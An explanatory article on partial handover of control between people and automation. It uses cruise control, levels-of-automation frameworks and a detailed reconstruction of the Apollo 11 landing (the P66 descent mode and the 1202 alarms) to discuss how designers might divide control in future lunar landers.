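# Partial handover of control: giving a person one subsystem while automation keeps the rest

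## What it means to hand over part of the control

In a partial handover, a person takes control of one part of an automated system while automation keeps controlling the rest. The alternative is a full takeover, in which the person takes control of everything the automation was controlling. Designers of aircraft, spacecraft, cars and industrial plants must choose between the two wherever a person may need to step in.

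Suppose a car on a motorway is keeping its lane and holding its speed automatically, and the driver takes the wheel to steer around debris. If that switches off all the automation, the driver has made a full takeover and must manage the accelerator as well. If cruise control keeps holding the speed, the driver has made a partial handover. The cruise control is then retained automation, which means an automatic function that keeps running after the handover. Neil Armstrong landed Apollo 11 with a similar division of control, steering the craft's tilt by hand while the computer ran the engine throttle.

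### Control loops, with the car as the example

Cruise control went on sale in 1958 as an option on the Chrysler Imperial, according to Caltech's *Cruise control* page. Cruise control is a control loop, which repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target, called the setpoint, and acts to close the gap. The device that acts physically is called the actuator, here the throttle valve.

A worked example from Runestone Academy, a site for online textbooks, has a setpoint of 65 miles per hour and a steep hill that slows the car to 58. The loop measures 58, subtracts it from 65, finds an error of 7 and opens the throttle further. Then it measures again. In the simple version that Caltech sets out, the fuel command *u* depends on the error *e* in two ways:

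*u* = *a* × *e* + *b* × (the sum of *e* over time)

The constants *a* and *b* set how strongly the controller reacts. The *a* term responds to the current gap between the desired and actual speed. Alone, it would leave the car a little slow on a long hill, because the extra fuel would vanish as soon as the gap did. The *b* term keeps growing while any gap remains, which eliminates the gap. In Caltech's simulation, the car's mass varied by a factor of three, and the controller still brought the car to the desired speed within about five seconds each time, without any information about the mass. A driver who takes over fully loses this steady correction and has to make it with the pedals.

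A driver using cruise control still helps control the speed, through a slower loop: watching the road, comparing the present speed with what looks safe, and changing the setpoint, perhaps from 65 to 50 at roadworks. Engineers call the fast loop that steadies the system the inner loop, and the loop around it that supplies its setpoint the outer loop. Adaptive cruise control also automates some of the outer loop by measuring the distance to the car ahead and adjusting the speed to suit.

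Control loops can be nested several levels deep. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) divide driving into four levels, where the output of each level is the goal of the one below. The first level turns a destination into a manoeuvre such as merging, the second turns the merge into a target speed that matches traffic in the next lane, the third turns that speed into a rate of deceleration, and the fourth turns that rate into an electrical signal.

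A designer can therefore divide control of a system in two ways. One is between neighbouring subsystems, such as steering and speed. The other is between layers, where the person sets targets and the machine meets them. Even what engineers call manual control is often divided by layer. Bailey, Jackson and Arthur, in *Handling Qualities Implications for Crewed Spacecraft Operations*, cite NASA's rule that crews must be able to control their craft manually, which NASA explains as being able to bypass the automated guidance and command the flight control system directly. The flight control system stays in place, so this is a partial handover by the definition used here.

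### Taking turns, acting together and dividing the task

The usual vocabulary for these arrangements goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. A person and a computer "trade" control when they take turns and "share" it when both are active at once.

Sharing control can mean that the driver and the automation act together on the same control, as when a lane-keeping system adds torque to the steering wheel. It can also mean that they act at the same time on different controls, as with cruise control. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, separates these cases. Power steering is "extension", because it adds to what the driver can do, and lane-keeping support is "relief", because it lightens the driver's load. In "partitioning", the person and the computer do complementary parts of the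 job. Inagaki's example is a driver who steers and lets the computer control the speed. The discussion below covers partitioning.

Dividing control also involves taking turns, because each division has to begin and end. Inagaki describes how airline pilots handle lateral navigation (where the aircraft heads) and vertical navigation (how it climbs and descends). Pilots usually do both themselves at takeoff. In the climb they may keep lateral navigation and give vertical navigation to automation. In the cruise they often hand over both, and during the descent they may take back either one. Taking back one function while leaving the other with the automation is a partial handover. Inagaki points out that if designers had to fix the allocation for the whole flight, they would have only four options, none of them practical.

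The person and the automation can act on the same control where their parts meet. A driver may grip the wheel while the lane-keeping motor is still turning it, so for a moment both are steering. The two parts can also share an actuator. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard behind the familiar "levels" of self-driving, counts differential braking (braking some wheels harder than others) as a way of controlling a car's sideways position. Because the brakes also slow the car, giving the driver the steering and the machine the speed leaves open who commands the brakes.

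Abbink and colleagues found no single definition of "shared control" in use. An early definition by Sheridan, in which the person supervises some variables and directly controls others, fits partial handover almost exactly. Their own definition is narrower. It requires person and robot to interact continuously on a task that either could do alone, and their first design rule is that each should directly perceive how the other is shaping its intent. A driver who steers with cruise control on cannot feel the throttle through the wheel, so this arrangement probably does not qualify. Abbink and colleagues divide shared control in cars into systems that blend the driver's steering command with a controller's and systems in which both apply force to the same wheel. Findings about either type cannot be assumed to apply when the person and the automation handle separate parts of the task.

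### Levels and stages of automation

Sheridan and Verplank also produced the best-known scale of automation. This is the simplified form that Sheridan published in 1992, as Inagaki gives it, reworded:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
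| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Inagaki places an aircraft's collision-avoidance system at level 4. The system announces one manoeuvre, such as a climb, and the pilots are supposed to begin it within five seconds, but they may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong.

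The scale was a response to a popular belief that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that it gave designers no guidance, but according to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the original work was never meant to provide any.

Sheridan later helped to refine it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving* (Carsten, Lai and colleagues, 2012) gives a driving example of each stage: a display that repeats road signs on the dashboard, a warning of slippery conditions, advice on which lane to take, and brake assist.

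Which stages are automated can matter a great deal. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was flying towards high ground near Cali, Colombia, when its ground-proximity system sounded a warning. The automatic sensing and analysis had worked, but the action was up to the pilots. They began to climb at once but failed to retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that retracting the brakes automatically at maximum thrust could have prevented the crash, since a pilot would be unlikely to want maximum thrust and extended speed brakes at the same time.

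The four-stage model still describes one task at a time, and a car whose driver steers while cruise control holds the speed has two:

| | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Sensor | Controller | Driver picks the setpoint, controller picks the throttle opening | Throttle actuator |
| Steering | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |

On the ten-level scale, the steering is at level 1. The speed is at about level 7, since the controller moves the throttle without asking and the speedometer shows the result. Averaging the two gives level 4, where a computer suggests one action and waits, which nothing in the car does.

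SAE International sorts driving automation features into six levels, from 0 to 5, by how much of the driving they take on. At Level 1 the machine controls either steering or speed, but not both. FAME's *Level 1* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, gives this as the current consensus. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1, and the driver steers. A parking assistant that turns the wheel while the driver works the pedals is also Level 1. The levels are adequate for sorting features by amount of automation, but a designer can't tell from the number whether the person controls steering or speed.

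People behave differently depending on whether they keep control of the steering or the speed. Carsten and colleagues had drivers make three trips of about 45 minutes along the same motorway in a moving-base simulator. Everyone drove manually on the first trip. On the second, some had adaptive cruise control and the others had automatic steering. On the third, everyone had both. The drivers were free to watch a DVD, read a magazine or put on make-up, and they did more of this as the automation increased. Growing familiarity with the road may explain some of that rise, since everyone went through the manual, partly automated and fully automated trips in the same order. But it cannot explain why the two groups differed substantially in how much attention they paid to the road on the second trip. The researchers found no explanation for that difference in existing theories of automation or analyses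 of driving.

An earlier simulator experiment by Young and Stanton (1997), which Carsten and colleagues review, had similar results. Automatic steering reduced drivers' workload, while workload with adaptive cruise control was no different from manual driving. The simulator had no motion base, which tends to make steering harder than in a real car, so the size of the difference between the two systems' effects is uncertain.

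Researchers dispute how far either model can predict what operators will do. Parasuraman and colleagues presented theirs as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how much. In a reply to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The levels and stages are safest used as a vocabulary for describing each part of the system separately.

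### The claim to test

The main argument for partial handover is that a well-chosen division of control adds the person's judgement and keeps what the automation does well. The driver who steers around the debris has seen something the lane-keeping system missed, while the automation keeps the speed steady. Another argument is that partial handover keeps the person attentive. Endsley and Kaber (1999) note in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that researchers had proposed intermediate levels of automation to keep operators involved, and so more aware of what is going on. Bainbridge (1983), however, warns in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator. A badly chosen division could leave the person with an awkward set of leftover tasks.

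The claim holds in a given system only if the part handed over can be separated from the rest, the person can manage the workload, and the person knows what the machine still controls.

Separating control can fail because of coupling, which means that acting on one part of a system changes quantities that another part controls. Bailey and colleagues studied this in simulated spacecraft dockings. If the thrusters sit ahead of or behind the centre of mass, a command to slide right also turns the craft, and in the worse arrangement the craft turns left at first. Letting the autopilot hold attitude (the craft's orientation) while the pilot controlled only the sliding motions reduced the problem but did not remove it. The autopilot allowed small errors before it fired a correction. One pilot reported not feeling "really in control". Control engineers have a formal test for whether control loops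 can be separated safely.

One reason to hand over less is the pilot's workload. In the same docking research, pilots who controlled all six motions (three sliding and three turning) had a higher workload, and their ratings fell short of the top grade even without coupling. The handover itself is also demanding. For an MIT thesis, Hainley (2011) had thirteen people fly simulated lunar landings that switched from full automation to one of three partly manual modes. All thirteen ranked their workload lowest before the switch and highest during it. All three modes kept some automation, so the experiment does not show whether a full takeover would have been worse. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own field, where researchers have usually compared shared control with manual control and have little solid evidence that sharing control avoids the known problems of taking turns.

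Knowing what the machine still controls is harder in a divided system than in one that is wholly manual or wholly automatic. Hainley had the pilots call out their altitude, fuel and location, and the callouts became less accurate after the switch. The callouts measured the pilots' grasp of the flight, but not whether they knew who was controlling what. Mode confusion is a false belief about what the automation is currently controlling. A driver who has taken the wheel and wrongly believes that all the automation is off will expect the car to slow when no one presses the accelerator, but it will hold its speed into the bend. A driver who wrongly believes that adaptive cruise control is still on will wait for the car to brake behind slower traffic.

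## Who controlled what in the Apollo 11 landing

On 20 July 1969 Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin descended to the Moon in the lunar module, which had one large engine underneath and sixteen small thrusters around its sides. The thrusters turned the craft. They could also push it sideways, but crews did not use them that way while landing. To move across the surface, crews tilted the craft so that the engine pushed it partly in the direction they wanted. Controlling the landing therefore meant controlling the attitude, which set the direction of the engine's push, and the throttle, which set its strength.

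In an automatic approach, one calculation produced both. Bennett (1972), in *Apollo Experience Report*, sets out the steps. The computer compared the craft's position and velocity with the values it was meant to reach, calculated how much time remained, and from that calculated the acceleration it needed. Newton's law then gave the thrust:

*T* = *M* × (*A* − *G*)

Here *M* is the mass of the craft, *A* the acceleration needed and *G* the acceleration due to the Moon's gravity. *T*, *A* and *G* each have a direction as well as a size. The size of *T* set the throttle, and its direction went to the autopilot, which turned the craft to match. In the last two and a half minutes of the landing, Armstrong controlled the direction while the computer continued to set the size.

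### The five landing programs

The computer ran the landing as a series of numbered programs. P63, P64 and P65 followed one another automatically, while P66 and P67 ran only if the crew selected them.

| Program | Who set the target | Who controlled attitude | Who controlled thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| P63, braking | Mission planners, in stored values | Computer, except for turns about the line of thrust | Computer |
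| P64, approach | Mission planners, but the commander could move the landing site | Computer | Computer |
| P65, automatic landing | Mission planners: no sideways speed, 3 feet per second downwards | Computer | Computer |
| P66, rate of descent | Commander | Commander | Computer, to hold the commander's descent rate |
| P67, manual | Commander | Commander | Commander |

P63 slowed the craft from an orbital speed of about 5,560 feet per second and brought it to the start of the approach. The engine could run at full thrust or at anything from 10 to 60 per cent, but not in between, so it ran at full thrust for most of P63. The computer adjusted the throttle only in about the last two minutes.

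Even P63 included a small partial handover. The craft began its descent with its windows facing the surface, and Armstrong had to turn it over so that the landing radar could detect the ground. He used his hand controller, a joystick, to rotate the craft about the line of thrust. The engine kept pushing in the same direction, so the computer could continue braking while he turned.

The turn was too slow at first. Bossart, Delashmit and colleagues (1969), in *Apollo 11 DAP Postflight Analysis*, traced this to a switch that set the scale of a display needle. Armstrong wanted to turn at 5 to 7 degrees per second and moved the stick until the needle seemed to show that rate. Because the needle was on its finer scale, he had commanded only about a quarter of that rate.

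In P64 the craft pitched forward so that the crew could see where they were going. The computer displayed an angle, and Armstrong could look along that angle on a scale etched into his window to see where the craft would land. He could nudge the stick to move the landing site by half a degree along the flight path or two degrees across it. The computer then flew to the new site, so he could change the target without controlling the attitude or the throttle.

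If nobody intervened, P65 began at about 150 feet, cancelled the craft's sideways speed and lowered it at 3 feet per second. Ragsdale (2019), in *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*, describes P65 as landing at the target latitude and longitude. According to Bennett, however, P65 did not control position, so the craft would have come down wherever P64 had left it.

To select P66, the commander turned a switch from automatic to attitude hold, which locked the computer's steering commands out of the autopilot, and then clicked a second switch that set the descent rate. Bossart and colleagues report that the Apollo 11 plan called for the crew to select P66 at about 500 feet. The planners had designed the approach so that at that height the craft would be moving forward at 60 feet per second and down at 16, conditions that the crew had accepted as satisfactory for taking over.

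### The alarms and the computer's load

The first warning came at 102:38:22, in hours, minutes and seconds from launch. A light came on, Aldrin asked the computer for the cause, and it displayed the code 1202. The alarm repeated at 102:39:02. After P64 began at 102:41:32, three more alarms came within forty seconds of one another: a 1201 at 102:42:18, then 1202s at 102:42:43 and 102:42:58. These times come from NASA's *Mission Report* (1971).

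Eyles (2004), a programmer who wrote part of the landing software, gives the fullest explanation in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*. The computer divided its work into jobs and always ran the one with the highest priority first. The longest job in the landing, SERVICER, started afresh every two seconds. It estimated where the craft was, calculated the guidance, sent out throttle and attitude commands, and updated the displays. Because it was so long, it had a low priority and ran in whatever time the other jobs left over.

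On Apollo 11 something else was taking up time. The rendezvous radar, which the crew would need for finding the command module again, was on standby. A mismatch between two electrical signals made its interface send the computer a stream of meaningless pulses, up to 6,400 a second for each of two antenna angles. Each pulse interrupted the computer for 11.7 millionths of a second. The worst case is easy to work out:

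2 × 6,400 × 0.0000117 = 0.15

That is 15 per cent of the computer's time. Tests after the flight suggested a maximum nearer 13 per cent. According to Eyles, the pulses came whether or not the rendezvous radar had power. Ragsdale leaves out this odd detail and describes two working radars sending more data than the computer could handle.

With the landing radar working, the computer had perhaps 13 per cent of its time to spare, and a display that Aldrin had called up to check the radar cut that to 10 per cent or less. SERVICER then failed to finish within its two seconds. The next SERVICER started anyway and took its own piece of memory while the unfinished one was still using another. The computer had eight small storage areas for jobs and five larger ones for jobs that did a lot of vector arithmetic. It issued a 1202 alarm when the small ones ran out and a 1201 when the larger ones ran out.

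Each alarm triggered a software restart, which kept the latest copy of SERVICER, cleared the unfinished ones and dropped anything the programmers had not marked as essential. In P63 that solved the problem for a while, because Aldrin's optional display was among the things dropped. P64 had extra work to do so that the commander could move the landing site, and the essential jobs alone left a margin below 10 per cent. A restart still cleared the queue, but there was no optional work left to drop, and the alarms kept coming.

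The alarms stopped when Armstrong left automatic guidance. Eyles writes that switching to attitude hold reduced the computer's load and that P66 reduced it further. Eyles gives no figure for the load in P66, so the size of the reduction is uncertain, but the timing fits the explanation well. After three alarms in forty seconds, there were none in the two and a half minutes that Armstrong flew by hand. Armstrong switched to get past a crater, and the lighter load was a side effect of his taking over some of the computer's work.

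The guidance kept working through all five alarms, according to NASA. Mission control had reviewed the alarm codes shortly before and decided that a 1202 was acceptable unless it came too often or the craft strayed from its path, so controllers told the crew to continue each time.

The computer's restarts distracted the crew. After a restart the display went blank for about eight seconds, and Armstrong never expected it to light again, according to notes that Eyles (1969) took at the crew's debriefing in Houston. He kept flying, reassured by the separate dials for height and speed, which still gave sensible readings. He would normally have studied the landing site during this part of the approach. Instead, he said, "Most of our attention was directed inside the cockpit".

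### From attitude hold to touchdown

When Armstrong looked out, he saw that the craft was heading toward a large crater strewn with boulders, and he decided he could not stop short of it. At 102:43:08, about 650 feet up by Eyles's account, he switched from automatic to attitude hold. During the automatic approach, the craft had been leaning back so that the engine slowed its forward motion. Armstrong brought it nearly upright, which kept its forward speed and carried it over the rocks.

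For the next few seconds Armstrong controlled the attitude, while P64 still controlled the throttle according to its plan for the original approach. At 102:43:20, at about 430 feet, he clicked the descent-rate switch and P66 began. He landed at 102:45:40.

The sources differ slightly over the two switches:

| Source | Attitude hold | P66 |
|---|---|---|
| Eyles | 102:43:08, 650 feet | 102:43:20, 430 feet |
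| NASA | 102:43:13, about 600 feet | 102:43:22, about 400 feet |
| Bossart and colleagues | 102:43:12 | 102:43:22, 410 feet |
| Ragsdale | 700 feet | 400 feet |

Most of the disagreement over height comes from the disagreement over time. Between Eyles's two readings the craft fell 220 feet in 12 seconds, or about 18 feet per second, so a switch four or five seconds later would have come 70 to 90 feet lower. By the start of P66 the craft was sinking at 10 feet per second, so it would have taken two seconds to fall from Eyles's 430 feet to the 410 feet that Bossart and colleagues read from the telemetry. The telemetry sampled the computer's display only once every two seconds, so nobody can determine the moment much more precisely.

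The difference over attitude hold may stem from a stick movement at 102:43:08, while the craft was still in automatic. Bossart and colleagues found the movement and concluded that it was an accident. In P64, moving the stick was a request to move the landing site, and the computer moved it further downrange. Four seconds later Armstrong switched to attitude hold, which made the request irrelevant. From then on, the same stick movement rotated the craft.

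He had already tested how the craft handled in attitude hold at about 5,000 feet, when he switched over for some ten seconds, tilted it a few times and switched back. In the debriefing he called the handling "crisp and responsive".

The last part of the flight took longer than planned. Bennett reports that an automatic landing needed 104 seconds from 500 feet and that the planners had allowed propellant for two minutes. Armstrong took 2 minutes 20 seconds from 430 feet. Ragsdale reports that Armstrong touched down with about 40 seconds of propellant left, 20 seconds before the rules would have required him to abort.

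Flying the attitude by hand also used thruster propellant. Bossart and colleagues put the amount at 51 pounds in P66 alone, more than the 40 pounds budgeted for the entire descent. The budget was based on simulations in which pilots used the stick much less.

### The descent-rate switch

Armstrong began P66 with a small spring-loaded toggle, which he worked with his left hand. Each upward flick slowed the descent by one foot per second, and each downward flick sped it up by the same amount. The computer added up the clicks to get a target descent rate, the setpoint of a control loop that adjusted the throttle until the craft was falling at that rate.

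Holding the descent rate was hard because, as Eyles explains, the throttle had to compensate for several changes. The craft grew lighter as it burned propellant, so the same thrust would have slowed it more and more. Whenever Armstrong tilted the craft, less of the thrust pointed upwards. He also kept changing the rate he wanted. A pilot controlling the throttle by hand would have had to correct for all of this while also steering.

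Bossart and colleagues plotted the craft's vertical speed through P66. After P66 began, the descent slowed from 10 feet per second to about 3.5, and the plot shows steady stretches at 3.5, 1.4 and 2.5 feet per second. These speeds are about one or two clicks apart, as they should be if the computer was following the switch. The telemetry did not record the clicks, so the researchers inferred them from the speeds.

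Between the steady stretches, the throttle command jumped by as much as 14 per cent of full throttle, and it could not fully keep up as Armstrong tilted the lander. The throttle also oscillated, for reasons engineers did not understand until after Apollo 12. Armstrong still said the switch had worked well and the ride felt smooth, though he could see the engine's pressure reading bounce.

Armstrong used the switch heavily. At about 300 feet he clicked it upward several times to slow the descent, so that the craft would have time to travel further. Ragsdale describes the craft as nearly levelling off there and again at 80 feet. Armstrong told the debriefing that his path looked "spastic" because he had changed his mind about three times. He could make each change with just a tilt of the stick and a few clicks of the switch.

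In the final descent, Armstrong controlled the craft's attitude with a stick that worked through the autopilot. He never moved the throttle and had no direct control over his altitude. He set a rate of descent, and the computer held it. NASA's summary says the craft was "maneuvered manually" to its landing point, which is accurate only for attitude. Armstrong also didn't switch off the computer, as people often say. He had planned to use P66 at about this height and did so as planned, not in response to a computer failure. The computer was still navigating, and he depended on it for thrust until he was on the ground.

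### Why nobody flew P67

P67 would have given the commander the throttle as well. Ragsdale writes that NASA quickly abandoned it before Apollo 11 because simulations showed that the pilot's workload was too high, but Bennett describes it as a mode the crew would not normally use unless P66 had failed. Both accounts could be true if NASA rejected P67 as a way to land but left it in the computer as a last resort. Later versions of the software dropped both P65 and P67 to make room for other changes.

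Ragsdale gives the result of the simulations in one sentence of a memo written fifty years later, without scores or the number of pilots. This is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the workload results from the docking simulations by Bailey and colleagues. The result is also easy to believe given everything the throttle had to correct for.

All six Apollo landings used P66. Ragsdale concludes that this combination of manual attitude and automatic throttle "worked best", but the six landings alone cannot show that, because no crew flew the alternatives to the surface. Pilots may simply prefer to fly by hand. Ragsdale points out that the Space Shuttle also had an automatic landing system, and in 135 flights no crew used it to touch down. That preference could explain why nobody used P65, but not why nobody used P67, which gave the pilot the most manual control. The case for automatic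 throttle is therefore stronger than the case for manual attitude control.

From Apollo 13 on, the software also allowed the opposite division, in which an astronaut worked the throttle by hand during P63 or P64 while the computer kept steering. The crew could display the thrust that the guidance software had calculated and try to match it. This would have been a backup for the automatic throttle. Eyles calls the procedures difficult and does not know whether anyone ever practised them.

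### Would an automatic landing have crashed?

Ragsdale thinks so. If Apollo 11 had stayed in P65, the memo argues, it "probably would have crashed" because the computer's estimate of its position was wrong by about four miles. (Apollo 11 never reached P65, so this must mean letting P64 run on into it.)

NASA found that when the engine lit, the craft was about 21,000 feet further along its path than the computer's estimate. But a craft can land safely four miles from its target. The landing radar measured height and speed relative to the ground below, and according to Ragsdale's own account, it corrected the error in speed at about 30,000 feet. P65 needed only height and speed, since it had no target position. The position error mattered because it took the craft towards ground that the planners had not chosen.

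So the outcome depends on what lay where the computer would have landed, and the sources disagree on that location. Armstrong reported that the predicted point was just short of a large rocky crater, with very large rocks covering much of the surface. NASA says the approach path led into the crater. Ragsdale puts the actual touchdown 1,800 feet west of the crater, and NASA puts it 1,100 feet beyond the point the computer was first aiming for. Together, these figures would place that point about 700 feet past the crater, since the craft was flying west.

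All three could be roughly right at different moments, because the predicted point was moving. Armstrong looked at it about four times, some ten seconds apart, and saw it creep downrange by about a quarter of a mile, twice the width of the 620-foot crater. The accidental nudge of the stick then moved it further.

Ragsdale describes the crater as steep-walled and surrounded by boulders the size of cars, and Armstrong compared the rocks to Volkswagens. P65 would have lowered the craft gently, with no sideways speed, but it could not distinguish a boulder from flat ground. A lander can tip over if one leg comes down on a rock that size, however gently it lands. A crash was a serious possibility, but Ragsdale's "probably" goes further than the evidence, because nobody can say exactly where the craft would have come down or how much clear ground there was between the rocks.

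The comparison also leaves out the crew's options of aborting or staying in P64 and moving the landing site. Armstrong had some sympathy with the second idea. He said in the debriefing that he would have moved the site short of the crater rather than beyond it, because the near edge looked interesting. He thought he could have started using the predicted landing point at 5,000 to 10,000 feet if the alarms had not distracted him. If he had seen the rocks that early, he might have avoided them without manually controlling the attitude or throttle.

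It is doubtful that moving the target in P64 would have been enough, because Armstrong would have had to choose a spot from a distance, and he could judge the size of a crater only to within a factor of two. He asked the planners of Apollo 12 not to shorten the time between 500 and 200 feet, because a pilot had to make the final choice of site in that range. P64 would have handed over to P65 at about 150 feet, and P65 did not let the pilot move the site. In P66, Armstrong could keep choosing the site almost to the ground.

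## Deciding which part to give the person

On Apollo, the commander took the attitude and the descent rate, and the computer kept the throttle. A designer of a new system has to propose a division like this before anyone can test it. One way to do so is:

1. List the functions that the automation performs, dividing them finely enough that each could change hands alone.
2. For each function, ask who has the information it needs, how fast the response must be, what an error would cost and who answers for the result.
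3. Give each function to the side that the answers favour. Where the answers conflict, consider dividing the function by layer, so that the person sets a target and the machine meets it.

Designers can easily overlook who is responsible for the result. A person who is responsible for what a machine does has to monitor it, which adds to their workload.

### The procedure applied to a lunar lander

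NASA's Artemis programme aims to land people near the Moon's south pole in 2028, in a lander built by SpaceX or Blue Origin. The functions to divide between the crew and automation include choosing the site, moving horizontally, setting the descent rate, adjusting the thrust and keeping the craft from tumbling.

The pilot and the machine each have part of the information needed to choose a landing site. *Handling Qualities Assessment of Manual Lunar Landing with Display Augmentation*, by Kramer, Dugan and colleagues, describes a NASA simulator with a laser scanner that measured the ground. A display coloured a landing zone 200 metres square by how dangerous its slope and roughness were. Armstrong had no such scanner or display. The scanner should be especially useful near the pole, where a low Sun casts long shadows. But the pilot knows what the crew wants from the site, and may notice a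 danger that the software was not built to recognise.

A bad choice of landing site could kill the crew. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026), slopes near the pole reach 20 degrees, but NASA's tilt requirement for the landers is 8 degrees, and NASA could not rescue a stranded crew.

Horizontal motion is slow enough for a person to control. If the pilot tilts the craft by an angle *θ* while the computer keeps the upward part of the thrust equal to the craft's weight, the sideways acceleration is:

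*a* = *g* × tan *θ*

On the Moon *g* is 1.62 metres per second squared, so a 10-degree tilt gives a horizontal acceleration of about 0.29 metres per second squared. The pilots in the experiment by Kramer and colleagues had to reach targets up to 75 metres from the centre of the landing zone. Covering that distance from rest, by speeding up for the first half and braking for the second, would take 2 × √(75 / 0.29), or about 32 seconds.

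Stabilisation is much faster. At the strongest setting in the same experiment, the thrusters could change the craft's rate of turn by 4.3 degrees per second every second. If they fired for two seconds with no correction, the craft would tilt by ½ × 4.3 × 2², or 8.6 degrees, and would still be turning.

Descent rate and thrust both concern vertical motion, but choosing each one requires different information. The right descent rate depends on how long the pilot wants to look at the ground and how much propellant is left. The right thrust depends on the craft's mass, tilt and speed, which change constantly and which the computer tracks.

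| Function | Who has the information | Response time | Cost of an error | Who answers for it | First proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the site | Both, in part | Several seconds | Tipping over, with no rescue | Commander and mission planners | Machine maps hazards, pilot chooses |
| Horizontal motion | Both | Seconds | Missing the site, or landing while sliding | Commander | Pilot |
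| Descent rate | Pilot for the purpose, machine for the measurement | Seconds | Hard landing or wasted propellant | Commander | Pilot sets the target |
| Thrust | Machine | Continuous | Hard landing | Builder of the engine and software | Machine |
| Stabilisation | Machine | Fractions of a second | Tumbling | Builder of the autopilot | Machine |

This is close to Armstrong's division, except that the machine now helps choose the site. The horizontal motion and stabilisation rows overlap, because a craft that moves sideways by tilting uses attitude control for both. The third step of the procedure resolves the overlap by dividing attitude control into layers. The pilot commands a tilt, and the autopilot produces it and keeps the craft steady.

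### Fitts's list and the objection to it

The best-known aid to allocation comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It compares what people and the machines of the time seemed to do better. Reworded, the comparison runs:

| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
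| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
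| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

According to the list, the machine should control the lander's thrust and stabilisation, because both require quick and precise responses, and the pilot should choose the landing site, because that requires judgement. The list does not determine who should control horizontal motion, and it does not cover the consequences of errors or who is responsible for them.

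Several entries are out of date. Computers now store far more than people do, and a laser scanner can measure a slope that a pilot can only estimate. A designer who updated the list and followed it strictly might also let the machine choose the site. As machines improved, the pilot would then do less and less, until only the awkward leftover tasks that Bainbridge warned about remained.

Dekker and Woods (2002) make a deeper objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that such lists are based on the assumption that a designer can move a function from a person to a machine without changing anything else. In practice, the move changes the work on both sides. Automation creates new tasks for people and new ways to fail, as well as removing old ones. They make the same criticism of the levels and stages of automation,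 and they want designers to concentrate on how people and machines will work together.

When the computer takes over the throttle, the pilot no longer adjusts the thrust but has to choose a descent rate, check that the craft is following it and recognise when the engine cannot achieve it. The computer's work also changes when the pilot takes over the attitude, because it has to adjust the thrust for tilts it did not plan, as it did when Armstrong tilted the craft.

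Addressing the objection for the lander would mean adding a column to the table for the new work each proposal creates. In the thrust row, the entry would be "pilot monitors the descent rate and the engine's limits". That proposal might change if the monitoring took the pilot's eyes off the ground for too long.

Designers still have to choose a division, and Dekker and Woods do not offer another way to do it. De Winter and Dodou (2014) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, arguing that it captures the most important regularity in automation, which is that people automate a function when a machine does it better. That is a good reason to use the list for a first draft of the division, but it does not answer the objection, because automating a function that a machine does better can still leave the pilot with a worse job.

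### Requirements for the allocation as a whole

Feigh and Pritchett (2014) give five tests for a complete allocation in *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation*. They use "agent" for a person or a machine:

1. Each agent can perform each of its functions.
2. Each agent can perform all its functions together.
3. The agents can carry out the allocation with reasonable teamwork.
4. The allocation supports the work as it changes over time.
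5. The allocation results from deliberate design decisions.

The test of individual functions covers training as well as natural ability. A pilot who could steer the lander after a year of practice cannot do so after a week. The Space Review's *The Mars Tax*, an essay critical of SpaceX's lander, cites a 2025 warning by the US Government Accountability Office that delays to the lander could leave astronauts without enough time or facilities to train on its controls. Without that training, the proposal to give the pilot control of horizontal motion would fail the test, even with the lander table unchanged.

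Testing all the functions together shows when the pilot has been given too much, which a designer could miss by working through the table row by row. NASA's simulations before Apollo 11 suggested that handling both the throttle and the attitude was too much, even though a trained pilot can handle either one. Functions can also go to another person. Shuttle commanders repeatedly told Bailey and colleagues that docking is a job for the whole crew. Because the researchers were testing one pilot at a time, they added automation to do some of the other crew members' work, such as calling out the distance to the docking port. A lander table should therefore include the second astronaut, who could read out height and propellant as Aldrin did.

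Coordinating the pilot's steering with an automated throttle is fairly simple, because the computer can measure the craft's tilt without the pilot reporting it. Choosing the site takes more coordination. If the computer recommends one spot while the pilot steers for another, the designer has to decide which choice takes priority.

The lander's work changes as it descends. High up, the pilot can't see small rocks and has little reason to steer. In the last few metres, the exhaust may raise enough dust to hide the ground, and the pilot loses the view that justified giving a person control of horizontal motion. The lander may need one allocation down to about 150 metres, another from there almost to the surface, and a third in the dust. A designer applying this test carefully would fill in the table for each stage.

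The requirement for deliberate decisions rules out allocating control based only on what was ready in time. This is a current concern for the new landers.

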